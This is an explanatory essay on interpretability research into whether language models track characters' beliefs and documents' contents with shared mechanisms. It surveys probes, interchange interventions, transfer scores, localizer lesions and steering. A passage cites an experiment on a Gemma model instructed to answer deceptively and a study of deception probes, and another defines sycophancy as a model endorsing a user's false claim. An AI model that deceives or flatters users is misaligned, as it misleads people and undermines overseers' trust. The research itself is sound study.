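# Do the internal mechanisms that track characters' beliefs in language models also track what documents state?

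## Beliefs, documents and what a transfer test measures

Language models often have to distinguish between conflicting accounts of the same object. For example, a text might say, "Anna believes the cup is blue. The note says the cup is green. In reality the cup is red." The right answer is blue if the question is about Anna's belief, green if it is about the note and red if it is about the cup's actual color. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested open models on similar texts without the note. Models with seven and fourteen billion parameters could answer questions about both the belief and the reality, though some needed a few worked examples in the prompt.

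The second sentence adds a document. The mechanism that supplies "blue" for Anna may also supply "green" for the note, or the model may use different mechanisms for people and documents. A *frame* is a perspective under which the cup has a colour (Anna's belief, the note's content, reality), and the question is to what extent the frames share mechanisms.

### How a note resembles a belief, and where it differs

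A belief or a note can be false from the start, or become false when the world changes. A false note can also lead to a false belief. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought (2026)*, which models how people reason about other minds, uses the example of a box with a candy label and a pencil inside. A friend who goes by the label believes that the box holds candy, so the label and the belief have the same false content.

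Sentences about beliefs and sentences about documents also share a grammar. "Anna believes that" and "the note says that" both introduce a claim whose truth the sentence leaves open. A system that learns from text may therefore represent both in the same way, as a holder, an object and a colour, whether the holder is a character or a document.

But a note cannot see, has no goals and cannot update itself. Suppose Ben paints the cup yellow in front of Anna, with the note lying next to it. Anna now believes that the cup is yellow, while the note will still read "green" until somebody rewrites it. Anna's belief also affects what she does, such as which cup she reaches for. To follow Anna through a story, a reader has to work out what she saw and when she left the room, whereas following the note mostly requires remembering what was written on it.

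Steele and colleagues distinguish *asserted* values, which the text states, from *derived* values, which the reader must infer, such as Anna's belief about a cup's colour when she saw Ben paint it blue but missed the later coat of red. Beliefs in stories are often derived, whereas the contents of notes are usually asserted. An experiment that compares a derived belief with an asserted note therefore changes two things at once, and any difference it finds may come from the inference and have nothing to do with minds. The experiment can avoid this by using a note whose contents the reader must also infer. For example, a clerk can copy the cup's colour onto a card on Monday, and Ben can repaint the cup on Tuesday.

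If Ben wrote the note, a model could store "green" as Ben's belief, and the mechanism that tracks beliefs would then handle the note too. A printout from an automatic sensor is a better test because it has no writer whose belief the model could store.

### Looking inside a model

A model splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of steps called *layers*. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, has 36 layers. A token's *activations* at a given layer are the numbers in its list after that layer. They define a point in a space with many dimensions, so researchers talk about *directions* in that space and about *subspaces*, the flat slices that a few directions span.

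Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of one layer, with some technical detail left out, as a sum:

new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each token separately. Information moves between tokens through *attention heads*. At each token, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at every token it can draw on. It copies more information from tokens whose keys match the query better. When the model has to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "blue" and copy information from there to "is", where the model produces its answer. In models of this type, information flows only forwards through the text, so the activations at "blue" can reflect the earlier words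 "Anna believes" but not the note, which comes later.

A *linear probe* is the simplest tool for reading activations. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a prediction. To build one for Anna's belief, a researcher would run a few hundred variants of the cup text through the model, record the activations at the end of each, label them with the colour in Anna's belief and fit the weights. If the probe then predicts the colour correctly on new variants, the colour is *decodable* at the end of the text.

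The remaining methods change activations and observe the answer. In *steering*, the researcher adds a direction to the activations. One candidate is the average activation under questions about Anna minus the average under questions about reality. If adding it to a question about the real cup changes the answer from red to blue, the direction seems to have had an effect, but large changes in arbitrary directions also change answers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, steered Qwen2.5-3B along a direction of this kind, between a painting's content and reality, and flipped 48% of answers. Twenty random directions of the same length flipped between 16% and 58%. The result could have looked impressive if they had compared it with only one random direction that happened to flip few answers.

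An *interchange intervention* is more controlled, since it uses activations the model itself produced. The researcher runs the model on a base text, in which Anna believes the cup is blue, and a source text, in which she believes it is red. The researcher then copies part of the source's activations into the base run and lets the model finish. If the answer about Anna changes from blue to red, the copied part carried the colour in a form that the rest of the model uses.

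The difficulty is to know which part to copy, because the information seldom sits in individual numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its two internal numbers mix the inputs:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

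The output is "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input from source to base should give "true". Copying h₁ instead gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". The network encodes the two inputs along directions 20 degrees away from the h₁ and h₂ axes, so rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees lines up its axes with the inputs. Copying the first coordinate after this rotation and then rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, and the output becomes "true".

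*Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, finds such a rotation by trial and correction. The model's own weights stay frozen. The search adjusts only the subspace, until copying that slice from source to base changes the answer as often as possible in the intended way. In symbols, with R a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace:

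h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. In the cup example, DAS would look for the few dimensions that, when swapped, change the model's answer about Anna from blue to red. The researcher would then test those dimensions on texts not used in the search.

A search with too much freedom can find structure where there is none. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a sufficiently complex mapping matched even a randomly initialised network to the algorithm of interest. Steele and colleagues use DAS to search only flat, low-dimensional slices, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

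### Decodable information may go unused

A probe can show that Anna's colour is recoverable from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step and not used by any later layer, or the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the colour. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

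Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of components and ranked them by how strongly a truth probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 components were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing components on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for components on only the probe's list and 1% for random ones. The 27% is close to a best case. Over five repetitions with smaller sets, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, so components on only the probe's list had some effect, though a clearly weaker one.

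The same thing happens with characters' beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) could decode whether a story's protagonist held a given belief with over 80% accuracy from some attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Steering along the direction the probe found barely changed the model's accuracy on false-belief questions, which went from 0.33 to 0.30. But steering along a second direction, which identified false beliefs held by the protagonist, doubled accuracy to 0.66. So a failed steering attempt does not show that a model ignores the information either, because the researcher may have steered along the wrong direction.

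Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* found that swapping certain middle-layer activations flipped the model's count, even though probes recovered little about the number from them. If a probe recovered Anna's belief but missed the note's content, that would therefore be only weak evidence that the two frames use different mechanisms. Recovering both would also be weak evidence that the mechanisms are shared.

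### The transfer score

A transfer test measures whether a subspace that controls a model's answers in one frame also controls them in another. The researcher trains the subspace on one frame, such as Anna's belief, and applies it unchanged to another, such as the note. The result depends on three numbers. The *own-frame flip rate* is the share of answers about Anna that the subspace changes as intended, and it serves as the ceiling for transfer. The *cross-frame flip rate* is the same share for answers about the note. The *random floor* is the share that a random subspace of equal size changes.

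transfer score = (cross-frame flip rate − random floor) ÷ (own-frame flip rate − random floor)

Suppose the subspace trained on Anna's belief flips every answer about Anna and 82% of answers about the note, while a random subspace flips 30%. The score is (0.82 − 0.30) ÷ (1.00 − 0.30), or about 0.74. A score of 0 means that the trained subspace flips answers about the note no more often than a random subspace does, and a score of 1 means that it flips them as often as it flips answers about Anna.

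These figures are invented, but they resemble real ones. In work on mental spaces, Steele and colleagues moved subspaces between frames such as beliefs, hypotheticals and past states. In Qwen2.5-3B the cross-frame rates were 0.81 to 0.85 with a ceiling of 1.00, random subspaces had flip rates of 0.28 to 0.38 across the models tested, and the average score was 0.73. They had set 0.7 beforehand as the threshold for a shared mechanism. Setting a threshold in advance is good practice, but 0.7 has no special mathematical significance.

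The score is sensitive to the floor. Copying any slice of a source text carries over some of its content, and in one of their other experiments a random swap in a single dimension flipped 58% of answers. With that floor, the 82% in the example would yield a score of only 0.57. A low ceiling can also make the score misleading. If the subspace flips just 40% of answers about Anna and 37% about the note, over a floor of 30%, the score is a respectable 0.70, even though the note result is only seven percentage points above the floor. Reports of a transfer score should therefore include the raw rates. They should also give the score in both directions, since transfer from the note to Anna's belief may be stronger or weaker than transfer from her belief to the note.

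A high score can also come from a subspace late in the network that only encodes the next word, such as "red". Swapping that subspace would change the answer to any question about colour, whichever frame the question concerned, so the score would be weak evidence about beliefs or notes. The interpretation therefore depends on where in the text the swap is made and how the answer changes. A swap may bring in a new colour from the source, or it may change which of the colours already in the base text the model outputs. Giving the source a colour that the base text lacks distinguishes the two cases. For example, the question might be about Anna, and the source text might be about a note and contain the colour brown. If the answer becomes brown, the swap has carried over a value. If it becomes green, the swap has made the model answer from the note in the base text.

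### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis, which has a precedent in linguistics, is that one mechanism serves all frames. Steele and colleagues explain that Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces treats beliefs, pictures, memories and hypotheticals as products of a single operation, which opens a partial context and puts values into it. Formal semantics keeps these contexts apart because they support different inferences. "Anna believes the cup is blue" does not imply that Anna believes the heirloom is blue, even if the cup is the heirloom, since she may not know that it is. If the single-mechanism hypothesis is right, a subspace trained on Anna should control answers about the note wherever in the text it is tested.

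A second possibility is that the model learns a mechanism specific to minds, because tracking a character's beliefs requires inferences about what the character sees and intends, and tracking what a note states does not. If so, a subspace trained on Anna should work for Ben and fail for the note. The test on Ben is essential because a subspace that also fails for him is probably tied to the name "Anna" or to the wording.

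The third hypothesis is that the frames share their storage, and separate mechanisms select which stored value to retrieve. Steele and colleagues report such a division for belief and reality (they call the parts a value slot and a router), so notes may work the same way. If so, swaps should transfer from Anna to the note at the colour word, where the model stores the value, but not at the question, where it selects a frame.

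| Hypothesis | Transfer from Anna to the note at the colour word | Transfer from Anna to the note at the question |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism for all frames | High | High |
| A mechanism specific to minds | Low | Low |
| Shared storage, separate selection | High | Low |

Testing only one location cannot distinguish all three. A high score at the colour word fits the first and the third, and a low score at the question fits the second and the third. Real models may also fall between the rows. For example, belief and note could share a selector that distinguishes both from reality. The score at the question would then be high for Anna and the note, and low for Anna and the real cup.

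### Representing a claim and accepting it

All of this concerns whether a model represents the fact that *the note says the cup is green*, which is separate from whether it accepts that the cup *is* green. The two are easy to confuse because the word "green" can be evidence of either. "What colour does the note give?" tests representation, and "What colour is the cup?" tests acceptance. With all three sentences in place, the correct answers are green and red respectively. Without Anna and the sentence about reality, "green" is a sensible answer to both questions, so an experimenter can't tell which of the two a subspace controls.

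Acceptance is harder to define. *Telling FIBS (2026)*, a study of probes that detect deception, acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something, and adopts a working definition in which a model believes a statement *given* the preceding text. Under one of its sufficient conditions, a model counts as believing a statement if it performs well on a body of training text that it could not have predicted well without taking the statement to be true. A model can fail to meet any such condition for "the cup is green" and still report perfectly what is written on the note.

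Characters can also read a statement without believing it. *Assertion and Belief (2026)* tests language models on situations of this kind. In some, a sign says *p*, but a woman named Robin doesn't trust the sign, hasn't checked for herself, and has no view. In another, the sign says *p* and Robin's glance suggests the opposite. She finds *p* more likely but still believes the opposite. A model that copied the sign's content into Robin's beliefs would get both kinds of situation wrong. Such cases are useful for transfer tests because the document's content differs from what its reader believes.

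A high transfer score from Anna to the note would show that the model uses shared machinery to attribute claims to them, but not whether it trusts notes. Sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject, concerns whether the model accepts a claim. The model may still have accurately represented the claim as the user's. To test how attribution and acceptance are connected, an experimenter could take a text with a note and no sentence about reality, change the colour the model has stored for the note from green to brown, and check whether the answer about the cup changes along with the answer about the note.

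## False-belief stories against false-photograph stories, in people and in models

Psychologists compared beliefs with pictures and signs decades before language models existed, and researchers looking for the parts of models that track beliefs still use their stories. The comparison grew out of the *false-belief task*, in the best-known version of which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds correctly choose the basket, while most three-year-olds choose the box. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith found that most of the autistic children they tested also chose the box, although their language skills were well beyond those of a three-year-old.

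A child could fail a false-belief task because minds are hard to understand, or because she has trouble with anything whose content no longer matches the world, including pictures and signposts.

### Photographs and signs in studies of children

Deborah Zaitchik (1990), in *When representations conflict with reality*, tried to separate these explanations by replacing Sally with a camera. In her *false-photograph task*, a child watches an instant camera take a picture of a toy. The toy moves while the picture develops face down, and the experimenter asks where the toy is in the picture. Three-year-olds tended to name the toy's current location. Young children found this question at least as hard as the one about Sally. Since a camera has no mind, this suggested that they had a general difficulty with outdated representations.

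Susan Leekam and Josef Perner (1991) gave both kinds of task to autistic children. In the photograph task, a doll was photographed in a dress of one colour and then changed into a dress of another. Most of the children could say which colour the dress was in the photograph, but far fewer passed the false-belief task. A general difficulty with representations should have affected both tasks, so many researchers concluded that understanding beliefs requires an ability specific to reasoning about minds.

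Perner came to think that a photograph was a poor match for a belief. A photograph shows a scene as it was when the picture was taken. If the doll changes from red to green afterwards, the picture is still a correct record of the doll in red, so it is not really false, despite the name of the task. Anna's belief that the cup is blue is about the cup as it is now, and it becomes false as soon as Ben paints the cup red behind her back. A child can answer the photograph question by remembering how things used to be, but to answer the belief question she has to deal with two incompatible accounts of how things are.

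Parkin and Perner described a *false-sign task* in an unpublished 1996 manuscript. A signpost points to an object's location, the object moves, and nobody turns the sign, so the sign is now wrong, as a false belief would be. The child has to say where the object is according to the sign. Children found this about as hard as the false-belief task, and success on these two tasks was more closely correlated than success on the false-belief and false-photograph tasks.

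Mark Sabbagh, Louis Moses and Sean Shiverick (2006) found a similar division among three- to five-year-olds. Children who were better at suppressing a tempting action did better on false-belief and false-sign tasks, but not on false-photograph tasks. This suggests that one mechanism handles beliefs and signs but doesn't prove it, because both tasks may simply require the child to hold back the object's true location.

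Documents can fall on either side of this division, depending on what they purport to describe:

| Item | What it describes | After the world changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's belief about the cup | The cup now | False |
| A signpost | The object's location now | False |
| A printed bus schedule in use | Current departures | False |
| A photograph of the cup | The cup when the camera captured it | Still correct about that moment |
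| A dated entry in a logbook | The cup on that date | Still correct about that date |

### The brain-imaging dispute

Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, scanned adults' brains as they read short stories, some about a false belief and others about an outdated photograph. The scanner measured blood oxygenation, an indirect sign of neural activity. The temporo-parietal junction, a region near the back of each side of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responded more strongly to the belief stories. It responded only weakly to descriptions of people's appearance, so the presence of a person in a story could not by itself explain the difference. Saxe and Kanwisher concluded that the region is involved specifically in reasoning about the contents of minds.

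Perner's objection to the photograph task applies here too. A brain region that processed anything misrepresenting the present, including signs, would also respond more to false beliefs than to photographs. Perner and colleagues (2006) therefore added false-sign stories and found that the left temporo-parietal junction responded to beliefs and signs alike, whereas the right one responded more to beliefs.

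Aichhorn and colleagues (2009) found the same asymmetry. The right temporoparietal junction also responded to stories about true beliefs, which suggests that it is sensitive to beliefs in general, not only false ones. The response to false beliefs appeared when the story supplied the relevant information, before the question.

The left and right junctions looked alike in the photograph contrast, and the difference between them appeared only with signs. The claim about the right junction has held up better. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) still lists the right junction among the regions that respond selectively when people think about mental states. The left junction's equal responses to beliefs and signs are compatible with a shared mechanism, but each measurement averages over a very large number of neurons, so different neurons there could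 be handling each.

Language models allow a finer comparison, because a researcher can record every unit separately and then switch it off.

### Using the contrast to find units in a model

Neuroscientists call a pair of conditions like this a *localizer*, because they use the difference in response between the two conditions to locate a brain region. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. A *unit* in that study is one number in the list of activations after a layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per list has 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains about 1,310.

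To look for units involved in *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states, they ran false-belief and false-photograph stories through each model and compared every unit's activations on the two sets. The score for a unit is a t-statistic:

t = (mean on belief stories − mean on photograph stories) ÷ √(s_b²/n_b + s_p²/n_p)

Here s_b² and s_p² are the variances of the unit's activations within each set, and n_b and n_p are the numbers of stories. A high score means the unit is consistently more active on belief stories. The researchers then *lesioned* the model by setting the top-scoring units to zero and measured how many questions about characters' beliefs it still answered correctly. As a control, they lesioned randomly chosen units.

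The method worked very well for language. Lesioning 1% of units, chosen by comparing sentences with strings of non-words, made the models shown continue "The quick brown fox" with gibberish, while random lesions left the continuation largely intact. The results were much less consistent for theory of mind, where lesioning the selected units specifically impaired answers to false-belief questions in only four of the ten models.

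The stories came from a set of ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories that Dodell-Feder and colleagues published in 2011 for brain imaging. The "photograph" stories include some about maps and signs, so the control condition mixes the two kinds of representation that Perner wanted to keep apart.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a larger scale. They used the same ten stories of each kind, but tested 11 language models on three collections of false-belief questions. They also tested mathematical reasoning in five other models that accept images. In each model, they compared the effects of lesioning the 1% of units with the highest scores, the 1% with the lowest scores and a random 1%, which they drew 15 times.

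Lesioning the top units did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of the three belief collections compared with the control lesions. Jamaa and colleagues also chose units by contrasting hard sums (numbers between 100 and 200) with easy ones (numbers between 1 and 20). Lesioning these arithmetic units reduced performance on all three belief collections more than lesioning the supposed theory-of-mind units did.

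This result is limited evidence, because a rule that takes the top 1% of units will select them even when no unit reliably distinguishes the two kinds of story. With only ten stories of each kind, many unimportant units can rank near the top by chance. The arithmetic localizer had 100 problems of each kind, so it may simply have been better at finding units that matter for some task.

The wording of the stories may also have affected the selection. Jamaa and colleagues averaged each unit's activations over all the tokens of a story. Because belief stories are full of people and photograph stories mostly lack them, a unit that responds to names could get a high score without tracking beliefs.

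The low-scoring units are also a strange control. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least involved in the task, but the t-statistic is signed, so the lowest scores belong to units that are more active on photograph stories than on belief stories. Lesioning these units sometimes harmed answers about beliefs, possibly because a mechanism for outdated representations also helps with beliefs.

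General damage is another possibility. *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (Petrova, 2025) reports on a study in which the few parameters behind a model's social reasoning were closely tied to how it processes word order and context. Damage to such parameters would affect both the model's answers about Anna's belief and its ability to read the story.

### A printed bus schedule as a control

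In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of stories by building four localizers with 1,400 stories in all. They wanted to know whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for *pragmatics*, the understanding of irony, hints and other meanings beyond the literal words. GPT-5 wrote 100 stories for each condition, following examples from earlier brain-imaging studies.

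The localizer closest to Saxe and Kanwisher's study contrasts stories about false beliefs and stories about desires with four kinds of control: outdated representations, descriptions of people, descriptions of other things, and mechanical events with a hidden cause. In one false-belief story, Tom drops his keys in a bowl and goes for a run. Mia moves them to a drawer, and the model has to say where Tom will look first.

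One story about outdated representations concerns a bus schedule printed last month. The transit agency has since made Route 9's departure an hour later, but the old paper schedules are still in circulation. The question is whether Route 9 departs earlier or later on the printed schedule, and the answer is "earlier".

Tsvilodub and colleagues include a bus schedule in the "false photograph" condition, alongside other outdated depictions. But a bus schedule is a document that is supposed to give current departures, so it has more in common with a signpost than with a photograph. Their localizer therefore searches for units that are more active on a character's belief than on a document's contents.

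Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the answer, after the model had read the question, and lesioned at most 1% of the units in each of 20 models. For comparison, they lesioned the same number of units with scores closest to zero. This control avoids the problem with the signed scores in Jamaa and colleagues' study. The selected units are harder to interpret, because Tsvilodub and colleagues rank units by the absolute size of the score and can therefore select some that are more active on the control stories.

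With the larger set of stories, lesioning the units selected by the belief localizer reduced performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.34 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95% credible interval from 0.20 to 0.47. This reduction was 0.27 larger than the one from control lesions. Across all the localizers, the reduction was 0.25, only 0.06 more than for the controls.

Another successful localizer used stories about economic games. In one, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question is about what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is about how much money he ends up with. Both questions follow the same story, so its wording cannot explain the difference in activations. This localizer produced the largest reduction, 0.59, which was 0.49 more than its control.

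However, the selected units also seem to matter for tasks that don't involve reasoning about minds. In 13 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested *entity tracking*, in which the model reads a list of boxes and their contents and has to state what a given box contains. For most of the localizers, including the belief localizer, lesioning the selected units reduced performance most on this task. Performance on verbal and story analogies did not fall as consistently.

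In false-belief stories, an object often moves, as Tom's keys do from the bowl to the drawer, but nothing moves in the bus schedule story. Entity tracking helps a model follow such a move and requires no theory of mind. The localizer may therefore have found units that track objects, which a model could need equally for "the note says the cup is green".

### Why subtraction cannot measure what beliefs and documents share

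All of these localizers depend on subtraction. Jamaa and colleagues explain that it removes the activity common to both conditions and leaves the activity specific to the task of interest. This is useful for finding units that respond more to false-belief stories than to false-photograph stories, but it is a serious problem for measuring how much of the machinery for beliefs is also used for documents, because it removes the shared activity.

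Suppose one unit has an average activation of 8 on belief stories, 8 on stories about outdated documents and 0 on everything else. A second unit has averages of 2, 1 and 0. The first unit's difference between the two kinds of story is 8 − 8 = 0, so the localizer does not select it. The second unit's difference is 2 − 1 = 1, so the localizer selects it if its activations are consistent enough. Lesioning the selected units would then leave the first unit intact, even if it is essential to both kinds of story.

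The first unit could end up in Tsvilodub and colleagues' control group, which consists of units that do not distinguish the conditions. Lesioning the control group would then harm answers about beliefs and make the selected units look less important by comparison. There is little sign of this for the belief localizer, whose control lesions lowered performance by only about 0.07, from 0.34 to 0.27. But a 1% sample of the units near zero could easily miss a small number of shared ones.

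A null result is just as hard to interpret. If a model used the same units for beliefs and documents, the scores would mostly reflect noise or wording, and lesioning the top-scoring units would do no more damage than lesioning random ones. Jamaa and colleagues found this pattern, but ten uninformative stories of each kind could also produce it. A positive result shows only that some units that respond more strongly to belief stories contribute to answers about beliefs. Units used for both beliefs and documents could still be ten times as numerous, or there could be none.

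A comparison in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study comes closer to the question. Their *simple* method pools all the control stories before it computes a score. A unit with an activation of 1 on beliefs, desires and outdated documents, and 0 on the other three controls, would average 1 on the targets and 0.25 on the pooled controls, so the simple method may well select it.

Their *conjunctive* method compares every target condition separately with every control condition and keeps the lowest score. The same unit would score 0 against outdated documents, so this method would drop it. The conjunctive method should therefore exclude units used for both beliefs and documents, which the simple method can retain.

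For the belief localizer, the simple selection had a somewhat larger effect on theory-of-mind tasks than the conjunctive one (0.34 compared with 0.26) and a larger gap over the control lesions (0.27 compared with 0.14). One would expect this if shared units mattered. But Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference when they compared the two methods across theory of mind and pragmatics together. The conjunctive method also applies the same strict rule to descriptions and mechanical events, so the two selections differ in more than how they treat documents.

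A more direct check would be to lesion the units that the localizer selects and then ask the model for Route 9's departure time on the printed schedule. AlKhamissi, Jamaa and Tsvilodub, each with colleagues, tested their lesioned models on other tasks. The check would need little preparation, because the schedule stories already come with questions and answers. It would still underestimate how much the mechanisms for beliefs and documents overlap, because the localizer favours units that treat the two differently.

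### Comparing tasks without subtracting one from the other

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by comparing each task with an altered version of itself. In one of their social tasks, the model reads that Ali has just won a competition and has to say how he feels. In the altered version he has just lost, so the answer changes from "joyful" to "sad". For each neuron in the model's MLPs they estimate how much it contributes to this change:

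contribution = (activation on original − activation on altered version) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

They then list the 0.1% of neurons that contribute most to each task and measure how much the lists overlap. A neuron important for two tasks appears on both lists, because neither task serves as the control for the other.

Han and colleagues applied this to 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. They also replaced the activations of the important neurons with those from the altered version. Doing this to neurons from social tasks reduced accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on non-social tasks.

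This is the strongest lesion evidence for some specialisation in social reasoning, although the effect was the smallest of the four domains. The drop within the domain was 32.0% for formal reasoning. Social tasks could look alike inside a model because they all mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues tested this possibility with GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but could not solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from the three kinds of reasoning, but these were not clearly separate from each other.

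The study does not show which neurons models use for questions about documents. Its nine social tasks cover emotions, relationships and norms as well as beliefs and goals, but none of the 46 tasks involves working out what an outdated photograph or sign shows. Questions about a note could rely on the same neurons as questions about Anna, or on the neurons for some other domain. Researchers could test this with the same method by using one task that changes the colour in Anna's belief and another that changes the colour on the note.

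*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, compares beliefs with photographs directly. Sahin studied attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with matched prompts that varied an agent's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer. She used causal mediation, a family of methods that includes interchange interventions, to find which heads affect the answer.

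Sahin found a group of heads in the middle layers that track whether an initial representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads affected the answer whether the representation was an agent's belief or a photograph, even though the photograph prompts contained no agent. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer. She argues that the model may solve false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting mismatches between representations and reality, and that its success is not due to memorised stories or to circuitry specialised for minds.

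Sahin's finding is much closer to the question about Anna and the note than any of the localizer studies, and it supports the idea of shared machinery. It need not conflict with Han and colleagues' result, since they examined MLP neurons and Sahin examined attention heads. A model could use the same heads to detect that a belief or a photograph is out of date, and different neurons to work out what a person will feel or do as a result. But Sahin's finding comes from one model, and other researchers have yet to replicate it.

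In the brain-imaging studies, the poor match Perner noted between photographs and beliefs could make beliefs look more special than they were. But Sahin found heads common to both kinds of story despite that poor match, so one might expect signs, which resemble beliefs more closely, to involve those heads too.

However, the heads may be responding to the order of events. In a typical false-belief story, the character's belief matches how things were at the start, and so does a photograph taken before the change. A mechanism that separates earlier states from the current one would work for both without representing beliefs or the contents of pictures. A sign that was already wrong when it was first put up would distinguish these explanations, because its content never matched an earlier state of the world.

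## Linear directions for what a character believes

Localizers and lesions can show which parts of a model matter for questions about beliefs, but little about what those parts encode. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues looked more specifically for linear directions that separate the statements a character believes from those she does not. Their main model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is small and now old, but later studies of belief directions still use their stories, labels and steering method.

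### Noor and the milk pitcher

The stories come from BigToM, a collection that Gandhi and colleagues built from templates in 2023. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The story has two possible endings, one in which Noor sees the swap and one in which she does not.

A statement about the pitcher follows. Zhu and colleagues labeled it true or false from Noor's perspective, and again from the perspective of an *oracle*, an observer who knows everything that happened.

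| Ending | Statement | True for Noor | True for the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

They ran each story and statement through the model without asking a question, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For every head they trained one probe per label:

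ŷ = σ(x·W + b)

Here x is the head's output, W holds the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. W also defines a direction, because moving x along W raises that probability.

Many heads predicted the oracle's label well, and the best averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. Most heads predicted Noor's label no better than chance. A group in the middle layers exceeded 80% in the main experiment, but the best head averaged only 78.3% over the 100 splits.

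### What the probes require

Noor's label depends on two simpler facts. Let s be +1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't, and let w be +1 if the statement is true of the pitcher and −1 if it is false. The statement is true for Noor exactly when s × w = +1. A linear probe can compute a weighted sum of s and w but cannot multiply them. So if a head encoded only these two facts, each along its own direction, a linear probe could classify at most three of the four rows correctly, or 75%.

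Zhu and colleagues tested their best heads against a baseline of 75%, and the top ten exceeded it by small but statistically significant margins. Some heads therefore seem to combine the two facts into something like Noor's view of the statement, though the signal is weak.

They also trained a four-way probe to identify which row of the table a text belongs to. The best head reached 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. This task is easier for a linear probe, although the result looks more impressive. For example, the score −s − w picks out the bottom row, where the statement is true for Noor and false for the oracle. It equals +2 in that row, 0 in the two middle rows and −2 in the top row. Similar sums pick out the other three rows. A four-way probe could therefore classify every text correctly using only whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true, even if the model never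 computed what Noor believes.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) infers from the separate decoding of the two labels that the model keeps the two perspectives apart. The probes for Noor's label support this somewhat, but the four-way probes add little. The ten best heads for Noor's label are all in layer 10, while the ten best for the four-way task are in layers 12 to 16.

### Steering the answers

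To steer the model, Zhu and colleagues added a direction to the outputs of selected heads as it wrote its answer:

x_new = x + Σ_h Q_h(Att_h(P_h x) + α σ_h θ_h)

For each head h, P_h converts the layer's activations x into the head's smaller space, Att_h moves information between tokens, and Q_h converts the result back. The added term contains the direction θ_h, the spread σ_h of the head's activations along it, and a strength α. The added term is zero for heads that were not selected. Steering 16 heads gave the steadiest results.

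Zhu and colleagues suggest that the direction from the probe for Noor's label had so little effect because a much stronger oracle signal masked it. The direction that doubled accuracy on false beliefs came from the four-way probe and points towards the bottom row, so it can be called the false-belief direction. Zhu and colleagues found it with statements about beliefs, then applied it to two other tasks, in which the model predicts what a character will do or infers a belief from an action.

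| Task | Steering | Correct, true belief | Correct, false belief | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief from what the character saw | None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Belief from what the character saw | False-belief direction | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Action from what the character saw | None | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
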